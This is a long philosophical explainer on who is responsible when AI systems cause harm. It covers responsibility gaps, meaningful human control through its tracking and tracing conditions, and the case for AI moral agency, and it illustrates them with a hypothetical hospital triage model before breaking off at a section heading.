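# Where responsibility sits when AI systems act: meaningful human control and the alternative of responsible machines

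## Who is responsible when a machine causes harm

The debate in moral philosophy and law over responsibility for AI systems is about who must answer when software that ranks, recommends or acts causes harm that nobody intended. It developed around learning machines and autonomous weapons, and now covers hospitals, cars and government offices. The debate is partly practical, since victims want an explanation and often compensation. It also concerns what can be a bearer of responsibility, meaning someone or something that others can properly ask to answer for an outcome, or can blame or sanction for it.

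In a hypothetical triage case, a vendor trains a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a hospital buys it. A nurse confirms 200 of the model's rankings every twelve-hour shift, which gives her about three and a half minutes per patient if she does nothing else. A patient comes in with a heart attack but without the textbook symptoms. The model ranks the patient low, the nurse confirms the ranking, and the patient dies. The vendor's engineers knew the model's limits but assumed that nurses would catch its errors. The nurse knew she was answerable for what she confirmed, but she thought the model was better than it was.

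Nobody here meant to harm the patient, and everyone involved can blame someone else. In practice, the nurse may well get the blame. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation has spelled out who answers for what. Whether the nurse deserves the blame depends first on what "responsible" means.

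### Senses of responsibility

Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense of responsibility. It covers whatever made a difference to the outcome, including the training, the purchase, the low ranking and the nurse's confirmation. The hospital is a sociotechnical system, an arrangement of people, organisations, rules and machines that produces outcomes together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the parts of such systems affect one another in ways that make it difficult to say who or what brought about a result. The model is certainly among the causes of the death, but being a cause is not enough to deserve blame, since the patient's blocked artery is also a cause.

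Moral responsibility is about which reactions to a person are fair. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes it as something a person acquires through what she has done, and which permits others to respond to her in certain ways. They may resent her, blame her, or just ask for her reasons. A person is answerable if others may ask for her reasons, even if she turns out not to be to blame. The nurse is plainly answerable for the ranking she confirmed, whether or not she is also to blame for it.

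Legal responsibility concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay, and its standards vary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability and some other forms of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A hospital might therefore owe a patient's family compensation even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy.

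These three senses concern responsibility for the death after it has happened. Forward-looking responsibility consists of duties to manage risks or bring about certain results. Long before the patient arrived, for example, the vendor had a duty to find out how its model handled unusual heart attacks.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about moral responsibility, and most accounts of it impose two conditions. The control condition requires that the person could decide freely and had suitable alternatives. The knowledge condition requires that she knew the relevant facts about what she was doing. In the triage case, neither the engineers nor the nurse met both conditions. The engineers knew where the model was weak but had no hand in this particular ranking, while the nurse could have overruled the ranking but misunderstood the model. Her ignorance does not automatically excuse her, because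 it also matters whether she could have known better and whether anyone at the hospital gave her the chance to.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break the ordinary rule for dividing responsibility between manufacturers and operators. Under that rule, an operator who follows the manual is responsible for the consequences, because she knows from it what to expect and therefore has control over the machine. If the machine does something the manual does not provide for, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

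Machine learning weakens the case for holding a machine's maker responsible for harm. A programmer who writes a procedure line by line can inspect and correct every statement. Someone who trains a neural network gets a large matrix of numbers, and can find out what the network has learned only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often while it is already in use. Test results then go out of date, and the designer has to tolerate errors because the system learns from them. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program itself. With each of these techniques, the maker gives up a little more control, and the environment in which the machine operates gains influence over what it does.

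According to Matthias, the operator often cannot supervise the machine either, because it has information the operator lacks or works too fast for anyone to follow. Sometimes supervision also costs too much. He thinks society will not give these machines up, since simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as medical diagnosis or traffic control. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

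This argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. It applies less to the triage model, which may well have stopped learning when the vendor shipped it. The vendor still cannot work out the model's reasoning from its weights, but it can test the model as much as it likes.

Another remedy is to have a human check the machine. Matthias considers this in a footnote about a system that identifies lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. He dismisses it because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to check it. The hospital is trying to avoid this problem by having its checker spend very little time on each check, but the less time she has, the closer the hospital comes to the unsupervised machine that Matthias had in mind.

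Matthias's cancer example also counts against the vendor. The designers of that system made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which is partly why Matthias excuses the programmer. Ranking a dying patient low is the more dangerous kind of error, and the vendor left nurses to catch it. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky product without a proper warning. So even by his account, the vendor could be responsible if it didn't properly warn the hospital.

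### What counts as a gap

Matthias identifies the gap by its cause, a lack of control. Himmelreich, who had found no definition in the literature with necessary and sufficient conditions, proposed one. On his account there is a gap when, and only when, all of the following hold:

1. the thing that acted was what he calls a "merely minimal agent";
2. nobody is responsible for what it did;
3. a human being who had done the same thing would be responsible for it.

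A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for its actions. "Decide" is meant in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop at a changing light. Himmelreich counts autonomous weapons, computer programs and organised groups as plausible examples, though some philosophers disagree about groups. The definition requires that a merely minimal agent performed the action, so it excludes floods and landslides.

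In that sense the triage model decided to rank the patient low. But unusual heart attacks fool people too. If a competent nurse, working carefully and without the model, would have made the same mistake, then a human in the model's place would have had an excuse, and the death would be a misfortune that leaves no responsibility gap. So suppose that the signs were there, and that a competent nurse with enough time would have moved the patient up. Whether there is a gap then depends on whether someone is responsible for the low ranking as things actually happened.

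Read strictly, Himmelreich's wording has the odd implication that there is no gap if the nurse bears any responsibility at all, however little of the harm her share accounts for. A weaker version suits hospitals and companies better. It says there is a responsibility gap when no one is *fully* responsible for a harm, but a human who had done what the machine did would be. The triage case is at least a serious candidate under this version.

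Himmelreich is unsure that responsibility gaps are bad in themselves. He notes that his definition seems to cover the actions of animals, and few people worry about those. He also thinks the usual argument that autonomous weapons create a gap fails. In his example, a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander had no control over that particular bombing, but did control whether there was any risk of one, because there would have been none without the order. Himmelreich holds that control over the risk is enough to ground responsibility in part, at least where the commander had a real choice about deploying the drone.

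The managers who bought the triage model are in roughly the same position as that commander. They could not have foreseen this patient's case, but they chose a system that would sometimes get patients wrong. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge. He wrote that it may be true that 97% of elevators perform close to their best, but that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and does not help to settle who is responsible. Himmelreich's view of control seems better, since people take responsibility for risks all the time when they drive or prescribe drugs. The managers can be answerable for the risk they took without having done wrong, since the model may have sped up care for far more patients than it failed.

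### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias was mainly worried about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think this focus leaves out most of the problem. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

A culpability gap exists when people cause a harm but have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented it. One example is a road crash that involves a driver, a carmaker, its software suppliers, data from other drivers and several public agencies. The problem is older than AI. Bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harms in which everyone had a small part, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Learning systems give people more excuses because it is harder to see how they work. Culpability gaps offend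 people's sense of justice, give those who can count on an excuse less reason to take care, and make victims less likely to receive compensation.

Moral accountability is the everyday practice of explaining one's actions when asked. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient. Suppose a patient has died and his daughter asks the nurse why he had to wait. If the nurse can say only that the computer set his place in the queue, moral accountability is missing, even if the daughter doesn't want to blame anyone.

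Public accountability is the duty of officials and public bodies to answer to a forum that can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences. The problem here is partly organisational, because when an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the officer who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the software some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. If the hospital is public and the vendor treats its model as a trade secret, an official inquiry into the death could also fail to get an explanation.

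A gap in active responsibility, which is forward-looking, arises when designers and users do not see their duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. The vendor's engineers, for example, assumed that catching errors was the nurses' job and did not see their own duty. The nurse saw hers, but with 200 patients to get through, she may not have been able to carry it out.

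The gap in active responsibility does not quite fit with the other three. In those, a question goes unanswered or nobody can be blamed. Here somebody has a duty and fails to meet it, which is not a gap by Himmelreich's definition, and failing in a duty is a standard way to become blameworthy. If the engineers should have realised that nobody can properly check 200 rankings a shift, then they are to blame for the death. This makes the four-way list more useful, because it draws attention to what people should have done before the harm, and examining that may close some apparent gaps in blame.

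### From weapons to hospitals

The best-known proposal for keeping people responsible, "meaningful human control", took its name from the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons-policy group Article 36, argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that meaningful control had to amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer", a standard that a nurse confirming a computer's prompts for the 150th time that day may not meet.

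The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words about individual attacks, which left it unclear whether humans had to control each attack, the weapon's critical functions, or the weapon as a whole. The same ambiguity matters in a hospital, where testing and regular audits might give people control over the ranking system, but controlling each ranking requires a nurse with time to think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a related complaint, that policymakers and engineers had agreed on a principle without a detailed theory of what it required.

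Diplomats have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, though the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, have been discussing them for more than a decade. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other campaign groups, urged the parties to set a one-year deadline for negotiating such rules. Their review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

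Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement because the convention works by consensus, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. The month before, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

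### The competing views

Philosophers and lawyers have asked this question about much more than weapons, and their answers to cases like the triage one fall into four camps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to keep responsibility with people by designing systems that respond to the relevant human reasons and whose results trace back to at least one person who understands the system and can rightly be held answerable. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively defends the view that an AI system could, under certain conditions, be a responsible moral agent itself. Advocates of "electronic personhood" want the law to give AI systems legal duties of their own, somewhat as it does companies. The philosophers whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call deflationists deny that every gap in responsibility needs closing, since bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone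 took reasonable care, and society accepts that no one is to blame.

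## How tracking and tracing keep responsibility with people

Meaningful human control still has no definition that everyone accepts, as Liu and Xu point out in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account has spread well beyond the debate about weapons, and work from 2026 on disaster drones, partly automated cars and coding agents uses its two conditions. Tracking requires that a system respond to the relevant reasons and facts, and tracing requires that someone understand the system and be able to answer for it.

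The account is in effect a reply to Matthias, who took control over a machine to mean being able to predict or supervise it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think responsibility depends on another kind of control, which people can keep even over a machine they don't steer from moment to moment.

### Why being "in the loop" is not enough

People often say a human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act without someone's approval. The triage nurse is in the loop because she confirms every ranking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this isn't enough for meaningful control, since someone may be able to change one part of a process without influencing the parts that matter more morally. The nurse can move a patient up the list, but she can't change what the vendor trained the model on or how many rankings the hospital gives her. A person in the loop may also have too little information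 or too few options, like the button-presser in Article 36's briefing.

The authors also argue that someone can make a deliberate choice that affects the outcome and still lack control, because they may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances or may not know what the system can actually do. The nurse confirmed the low ranking deliberately, and the patient would have moved up if she had overruled it, but she overrated the model.

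A government also can't solve the problem just by passing a law that names someone as responsible. If that person didn't have the relevant control, punishing them would be unfair, and the paper adds that a court might well refuse to convict. The paper therefore uses the philosophy of free will to explain what the relevant control is.

### Choosing a theory of responsibility

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for their actions if those actions have ordinary causes, such as genes, brain processes and upbringing. Incompatibilists think responsibility requires a special power to escape such causes. Some of them, the libertarians (unrelated to the political movement), believe humans have this power. Free will sceptics believe nobody has it, and therefore that nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible without it.

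Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism mainly because it does not tie responsibility to a power that only humans have. If it did, giving a decision to a machine might seem to remove responsibility from that decision automatically. Unlike the sceptics, compatibilists can also distinguish a person's action from a natural event such as a landslide, as anyone who wants to keep people responsible must.

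A libertarian could reply that the commander uses her special power when she launches an autonomous weapon, and that her responsibility requires no other freedom. That seems right, so the case for compatibilism here is weaker than it first looks. This may not matter much, because the authors take no side in the general debate. They say only that one compatibilist theory is a promising place to start, whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility.

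Early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought, roughly, that a person acts freely when she does what she wants and nobody forces her. But someone with a serious mental disorder may also do what he wants, and people don't usually hold him responsible. Present-day compatibilists therefore base responsibility on the capacity to control one's actions rationally.

### Guidance control

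Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if she could have chosen and done something else. She has guidance control if she guided what she actually did in the right way, even if she had no alternative. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control.

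The usual support for this is a type of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own. If Jones had been about to do otherwise, another man, Black, would have made him shoot, but Black never has to step in. Jones seems responsible even though Smith would have been shot whatever Jones chose. Some compatibilists answer that Jones did have the ability to do otherwise, and that Black would only have stopped him from using it. If Fischer is right, though, the common requirement that a responsible person have had suitable alternatives is a mistake, and responsibility depends on the process that led to the action.

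On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person has guidance control over an action when it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" just means the process that leads to the action. "Moderately" is there because Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, found a strong version of reasons-responsiveness too demanding and a weak version too lax. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, break the moderate version down into two requirements:

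- **Regular receptivity.** There is a range of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to act differently, and she recognises that reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity.** There is at least one possible situation in which she recognises such a reason and acts on it.

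Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Something is badly wrong with the way she decides, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that she isn't responsible for buying the ticket. The reactivity requirement is much weaker because Fischer and Ravizza believe that a mechanism that can react to any reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Other philosophers have heavily criticised that claim.

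Failures of responsiveness explain many ordinary excuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He knows he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely hard for him to go outside.

Being responsive to reasons isn't enough for responsibility, because someone could have implanted the whole mechanism. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons competently and still not be responsible for what she does. So the mechanism must also be the agent's own, and responsibility depends partly on her history, according to a review of Fischer's essay collection *My Way* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. For Fischer, this consists largely in coming to believe, during a moral upbringing, that her choices affect the world and that she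 is a fair target for other people's moral reactions to those effects. Her evidence must also support these beliefs in an appropriate way.

Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense. She knows the coin is random and has chosen to rely on it, so she can't blame the coin afterwards. A hospital that knows a model's limits and chooses to rely on it is in much the same position.

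### Extending the mechanism to machines

Fischer and Ravizza focused mostly on what happens inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a human mind can extend beyond the brain. If so, an autonomous system could be part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. In the triage case, we would then ask whether the whole arrangement of model, screen, nurse, schedule and hospital rules responds to reasons, and whether it is anyone's own.

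The step needs less than Clark and Chalmers claim. It is enough that the hospital's staff act through the triage model when they decide who waits, which is hard to deny. The model doesn't have to be literally part of the nurse's mind. Longo likewise treats meaningful human control as a property of a sociotechnical system, one that people have to maintain through design, training, deployment and review.

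The analogy is weaker for ownership. A person's way of making decisions belongs to her alone, but the hospital's way of ranking patients is the work of engineers, managers and nurses, none of whom made or understands all of it. So while reasons-responsiveness carries over to machines fairly easily as the tracking condition, the ownership condition needs much more change to become the tracing condition.

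### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who used it to explain what it is to know something. On his view, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present it, a person S knows a proposition P when:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which are about what *would* happen. Condition 3 is about what S would believe if P were false. An ordinary logical "if P is false, then S does not believe it" wouldn't test this, because it holds automatically whenever P is true. Condition 4 adds to the requirements that P is true and that S believes it, because it also covers other situations in which P is true, so S's belief can't be a fluke.

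In the paper's example, a tennis fan watches Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, leaves to make coffee, and comes back to see Federer serving for the match. He switches off the television, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer has won. He fails condition 3, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

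People often form beliefs with the help of a method or device, so the conditionals can test devices too. Suppose a soldier uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system passes if it would report no children when there were none and would report them when there were. If it fails the first test, it gives false alarms, and if it fails the second, it misses children who are there. For the soldier's purpose, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is in an emergency department.

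### Huskies, wolves and heart attacks

A system can get every answer right without tracking what its users care about. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from machine-learning research, an algorithm learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and then classifies new pictures without a mistake. But most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the algorithm was only checking for snow. To track wolves, it would have to meet these conditions:

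1. When someone shows it a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If someone were to show it an animal that is not a wolf, in any of a great variety of settings, it would not answer "wolf".
3. If someone were to show it a wolf, in any of a great variety of settings, it would answer "wolf".

The algorithm meets the first condition on the pictures it has been given so far. It fails the second, since it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Presumably it also fails the third, because it would label a wolf on grass a husky. Testers could add any number of similar photographs without finding either failure, so they would have to photograph some huskies in the snow.

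The triage model may have gone wrong in a similar way. If most heart-attack patients in its training data had the textbook symptoms, it could have learned to respond to those symptoms and still scored very well in the vendor's tests. The most important conditional would then be false: if a patient were having a heart attack, the model would rank that patient as urgent.

### Facts and reasons

So far this concerns only whether a system gets the facts right, which Longo calls world-tracking. The tracking condition also requires the system to respond to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible, which he calls reason-tracking. The basic idea, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) put it in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, is that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different.

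One of these relations can hold without the other. During a flu outbreak, doctors at the hospital might decide that frail patients with mild symptoms should no longer wait for hours. If nobody can adjust how the model ranks patients, these patients will go on waiting, even though the model still estimates everyone's condition correctly. The model then fails the tracking condition because its rankings didn't change with the doctors' reasons.

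Nozick had already extended tracking from beliefs to actions, according to *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), a Harvard University course handout. Roughly, a person's action tracks rightness if it is right, she would not do it if it were not permitted, and she would do it if it were mandatory. Nozick eventually decided that this described something worth having, but not free will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition differs from his because it ties the system to people's reasons, which can be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can therefore have meaningful control over the weapon. They leave whose reasons count to be decided case by case.

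The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software separates the people from the effects. It isn't enough for the system to respond to these reasons if nobody can show that it does. If a model keeps learning in use, testing it only on the day of delivery would presumably not be enough either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the machine to have any general capacity for moral understanding, just as a thermometer can track the temperature without understanding heat.

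### How much tracking is enough

No real system gets everything right, and many AI systems work with probabilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A robot in a hospital, for instance, should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They don't say how to measure responsiveness, which is an important omission.

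Todd and Tognazzini found a problem in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They imagine Tony, who slaps someone to amuse his friends. Tony can recognise that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognise this about the person he slaps. His mechanism appears to meet the requirements for moderate responsiveness, since it works well in almost every case and nobody expects perfection. Yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible for failing to act on a reason he couldn't recognise. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against what he did.

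The triage model's blind spot is like Tony's. It may pick out nearly every heart attack but miss all those of one unusual kind. Because such patients are rare, the model could easily pass a threshold based on overall accuracy. This can't be what the authors want, since they say their husky classifier tracked the wrong property even though it made no mistakes on the pictures it classified. Their condition also refers to the reasons relevant *in the circumstances*, which is close to the repair for Tony. The best version of the tracking condition would therefore set a threshold for each morally important type of case, so that the vendor couldn't use thousands of easy patients to make up for the ones its model always gets wrong.

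Whether a device tracks something also depends on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel perfectly well for a crew that knows about the error, because they can correct for it, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. By the same reasoning, the triage model might be under adequate control at a hospital where nurses know which heart attacks it misses and have time to look for them. The same software could fail the condition at a hospital where nurses lack that knowledge or time.

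### Tracing

Because of the fuel gauge, it matters who knows what, and the tracing condition covers this. Philosophers use "tracing" for cases in which someone is responsible for an outcome although she didn't meet the conditions for responsibility when she caused it. The standard example is a drunk driver. When he crashes, he may be too drunk to control the car or think properly, but he was sober when he decided to drink, and he knew he would be driving afterwards. His responsibility for the crash traces back to that decision. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

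The drunk driver case involves one person and a car that makes no decisions, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to extend tracing to cases with many people and machines that make some of the decisions. They use an example about pilots from van den Hoven's earlier work. Modern aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that can make a plane swerve and coordinate with another plane that has come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system, but they can override it and sometimes should, for example if the other pilot is obviously overriding her own system.

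According to van den Hoven, a pilot is supposed to check beforehand whether his working environment will let him meet his obligations, or have somebody else check it for him. Suppose he later ought to override the system to prevent a collision, but the cockpit doesn't allow him to do so in time. It may seem unfair to blame him for not doing something he couldn't do, but he is responsible for the collision if he could have made or arranged the check and didn't.

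A pilot cannot inspect everything himself, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and one of them did not, responsibility may trace back to that person. The paper also concludes that designers must build systems so that users can find out without undue difficulty whether the system will let them do their job.

This fits the triage case quite well. Before the patient arrived, the nurse could see how little time she had for each ranking. If she thought it wasn't enough, she arguably had a duty to tell someone. But she could not have found out on her own which heart attacks the model tends to miss. The vendor would have had to make that information easy to find, for example on the screen where she confirms the ranking.

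### The two parts of the tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires that there be at least one human being, somewhere in the system's design or use, who

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that people may be justified in blaming them, or in reacting morally in other ways, given their role and what the system does.

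The two parts closely follow Fischer's account of taking responsibility. Part (a) corresponds to the belief that one's choices have effects, and part (b) to the belief that one is a fair target for people's reactions. The same person has to satisfy both parts.

That person need not be close to the harm. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that an operator decide on each attack at nearly the time it happens. Mark Roorda thinks this is unnecessary if commanders follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's. He argues that a commander who follows them will use the weapon only where it behaves as she intends, and that if she uses it elsewhere, the blame clearly traces back to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that someone can have control from a distance, well before the attack, but they don't think existing procedures will ensure it.

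Their doubt is practical. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law of war where it would be used, how much supervision it may need, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, how well its software resists tampering, and how much training its operators have had. Requiring commanders to assess all this doesn't make them able to do it. Part (b) is also at risk, because people who depend on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results, as several researchers have argued.

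### A gap between two groups of people

One case in the paper shows why the same person needs to satisfy both parts. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits very well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders know these decisions are theirs, but have had too little training and think the weapon is better than it is. Nobody intends to misuse it, but according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, nobody satisfies the tracing condition, and there is arguably a responsibility gap.

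The triage case has the same structure:

| | Knows the system's limits | Expects to answer for what it does |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's programmers | Yes | No |
| The military commanders | No | Yes |
| The triage vendor's engineers | Yes | No |
| The triage nurse | No | Yes |

The knowledge that the condition requires exists somewhere, but no single person has all of it. The hospital's managers chose the model and could expect questions about that choice. But if they had seen only an overall accuracy figure, they would have known that the model makes mistakes, but not that it makes them with unusual heart attacks, so they too would fail part (a). If even one manager had read the detailed test results and understood that the choice was hers to defend, the death would trace back to her.

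The definition says that someone must understand these things *or be in a position to*, and the second option is ambiguous. Read loosely, it lets the engineers pass, since they could easily have worked out that people would hold them to account for a model they had built. The weapon's programmers would pass too, and the paper's own example would contain no gap. The paper evidently means something stricter. It rejects the assumption that commanders can assess a weapon just because the rules require it, and it says that a system may be outside meaningful control if commanders don't feel that its actions are their own. The phrase makes most sense if someone is in a position to understand only when their training, role and available time make it realistic that they will. In the triage case, the engineers would then fail part (b) if their company always treated errors as the hospital's business.

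Failing the tracing condition doesn't clear everyone of blame. The engineers' failure to ask how long a nurse has for each patient is a little like the driver's decision to drink, so some responsibility may trace back to it. The "arguably" in the paper's verdict is therefore justified. But the case is certainly one in which nobody was likely to prevent the harm.

### Designing the device, its surroundings and the institutions

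Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want their conditions to be design requirements, so that ethical demands shape a technology while it can still be changed. They distinguish three levels of design.

At the level of the device, designers can make the system respond better to the relevant facts and reasons. How much better it must respond depends on its job. An automated car has to obey all the traffic rules and sometimes a few unwritten conventions, but it doesn't need to follow the norms of nursing. The triage vendor could train its model on many more examples of unusual heart attacks, or have it give no ranking when its confidence is low.

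Designers can restrict the system's environment to keep it away from cases it handles badly. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it drives only in separate lanes without cyclists. This is an attractive feature of the account, because people don't have to wait for a perfect machine. In the hospital, staff could send every patient with a known heart condition straight to a doctor, so the model never ranks them.

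The tracing condition adds a third level, that of social and institutional practices. At this level, designers have to divide the work between people and machines, and also find out whether people will do their part. With assisted cruise control, for example, someone has to investigate whether drivers are able and motivated to carry out the tasks left to them, and drivers may need new kinds of training or licences as a result. Researchers have since begun to collect such evidence. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with measures of their behaviour.

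The triage hospital went wrong mainly at this institutional level. Even with an imperfect model, it might have avoided the harm if it had told its nurses about the model's weak spots and given each of them only 60 rankings a shift, or twelve minutes per patient. New liability rules alone would have done less, because they might have settled who pays the family but would still have left the nurse with 200 rankings to confirm.

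### Tracing as prevention

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the purpose of tracing is to prevent bad outcomes, as well as to help investigators follow a chain of decisions back to someone to blame after an accident. The condition requires that there always be individual people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent such outcomes. A person who knows what a system can't do, and knows that she will have to answer for it, has both the information and the motive to act early. At the hospital, such a person could have compared the model's known errors with the nurse's workload months before the patient arrived.

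She would also have needed the power to change something. The definition's two parts mention only what a person understands, though the reference to people who are "capable" of prevention suggests that power was meant as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, explicitly advises giving responsibility only to people who have an effective way to intervene, because an organisation that gives one person nominal responsibility and another the control preserves the gap by design. The guide has little hard evidence for this advice, but the triage case shows why it is sensible. If the hospital had made someone its head of AI safety but given her no say over the purchase or the shifts, she could have understood everything the tracing condition requires, and the nurse would still have had just as little time for each patient.

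## The case for treating an AI system as morally responsible

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory partly because it doesn't tie responsibility to a power that only humans have. That choice also helps their opponents. If responsibility depends on responding to reasons in the right way, a machine might one day do this well enough to be responsible itself. List, a philosopher who also works on group agency, arrives at this possibility from another direction, by comparing AI systems with companies. His argument, which he puts forward tentatively, has five steps:

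1. Some organised groups, such as companies, are agents in their own right.
2. Sufficiently autonomous AI systems are agents in their own right too.
3. When such an agent causes harm, the responsibility of all the people involved may not add up to what the harm seems to call for.
4. An agent can bear responsibility itself if it has moral agency, knowledge and control.
5. Nothing in principle prevents a machine from having all three.

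If these steps are right, an AI system could be morally responsible. Whether any existing system is morally responsible depends on what it can do.

### Companies as agents

List thinks that statements like "the company wants higher profits" are often literally true of the company, and not just a way of saying what its managers want. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations have explained the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union the same way. List argues that if we can't explain how something behaves without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is the same kind of reason we have for believing in gravity.

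This covers only some groups. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent explains nothing, and workers who go on strike together cooperate but remain separate agents.

A company's views can also differ from those of its members. List cites formal results showing that a group's position on a question doesn't generally depend only on its members' views on that question. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's position. For example, suppose three managers decide whether the hospital buys the triage model. Under the rules, they must buy it if a majority agrees that it is accurate enough, a majority agrees that nurses can check it, and a majority agrees that the hospital can afford it.

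| | Accurate enough? | Can nurses check it? | Affordable? | Should the hospital buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result under the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hospital buys the model, although all three managers think it shouldn't. They may be to blame for following such a bad procedure. But none of them favoured the purchase, so it is more natural to say that the hospital decided to buy the model than that any of them did.

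### From companies to machines

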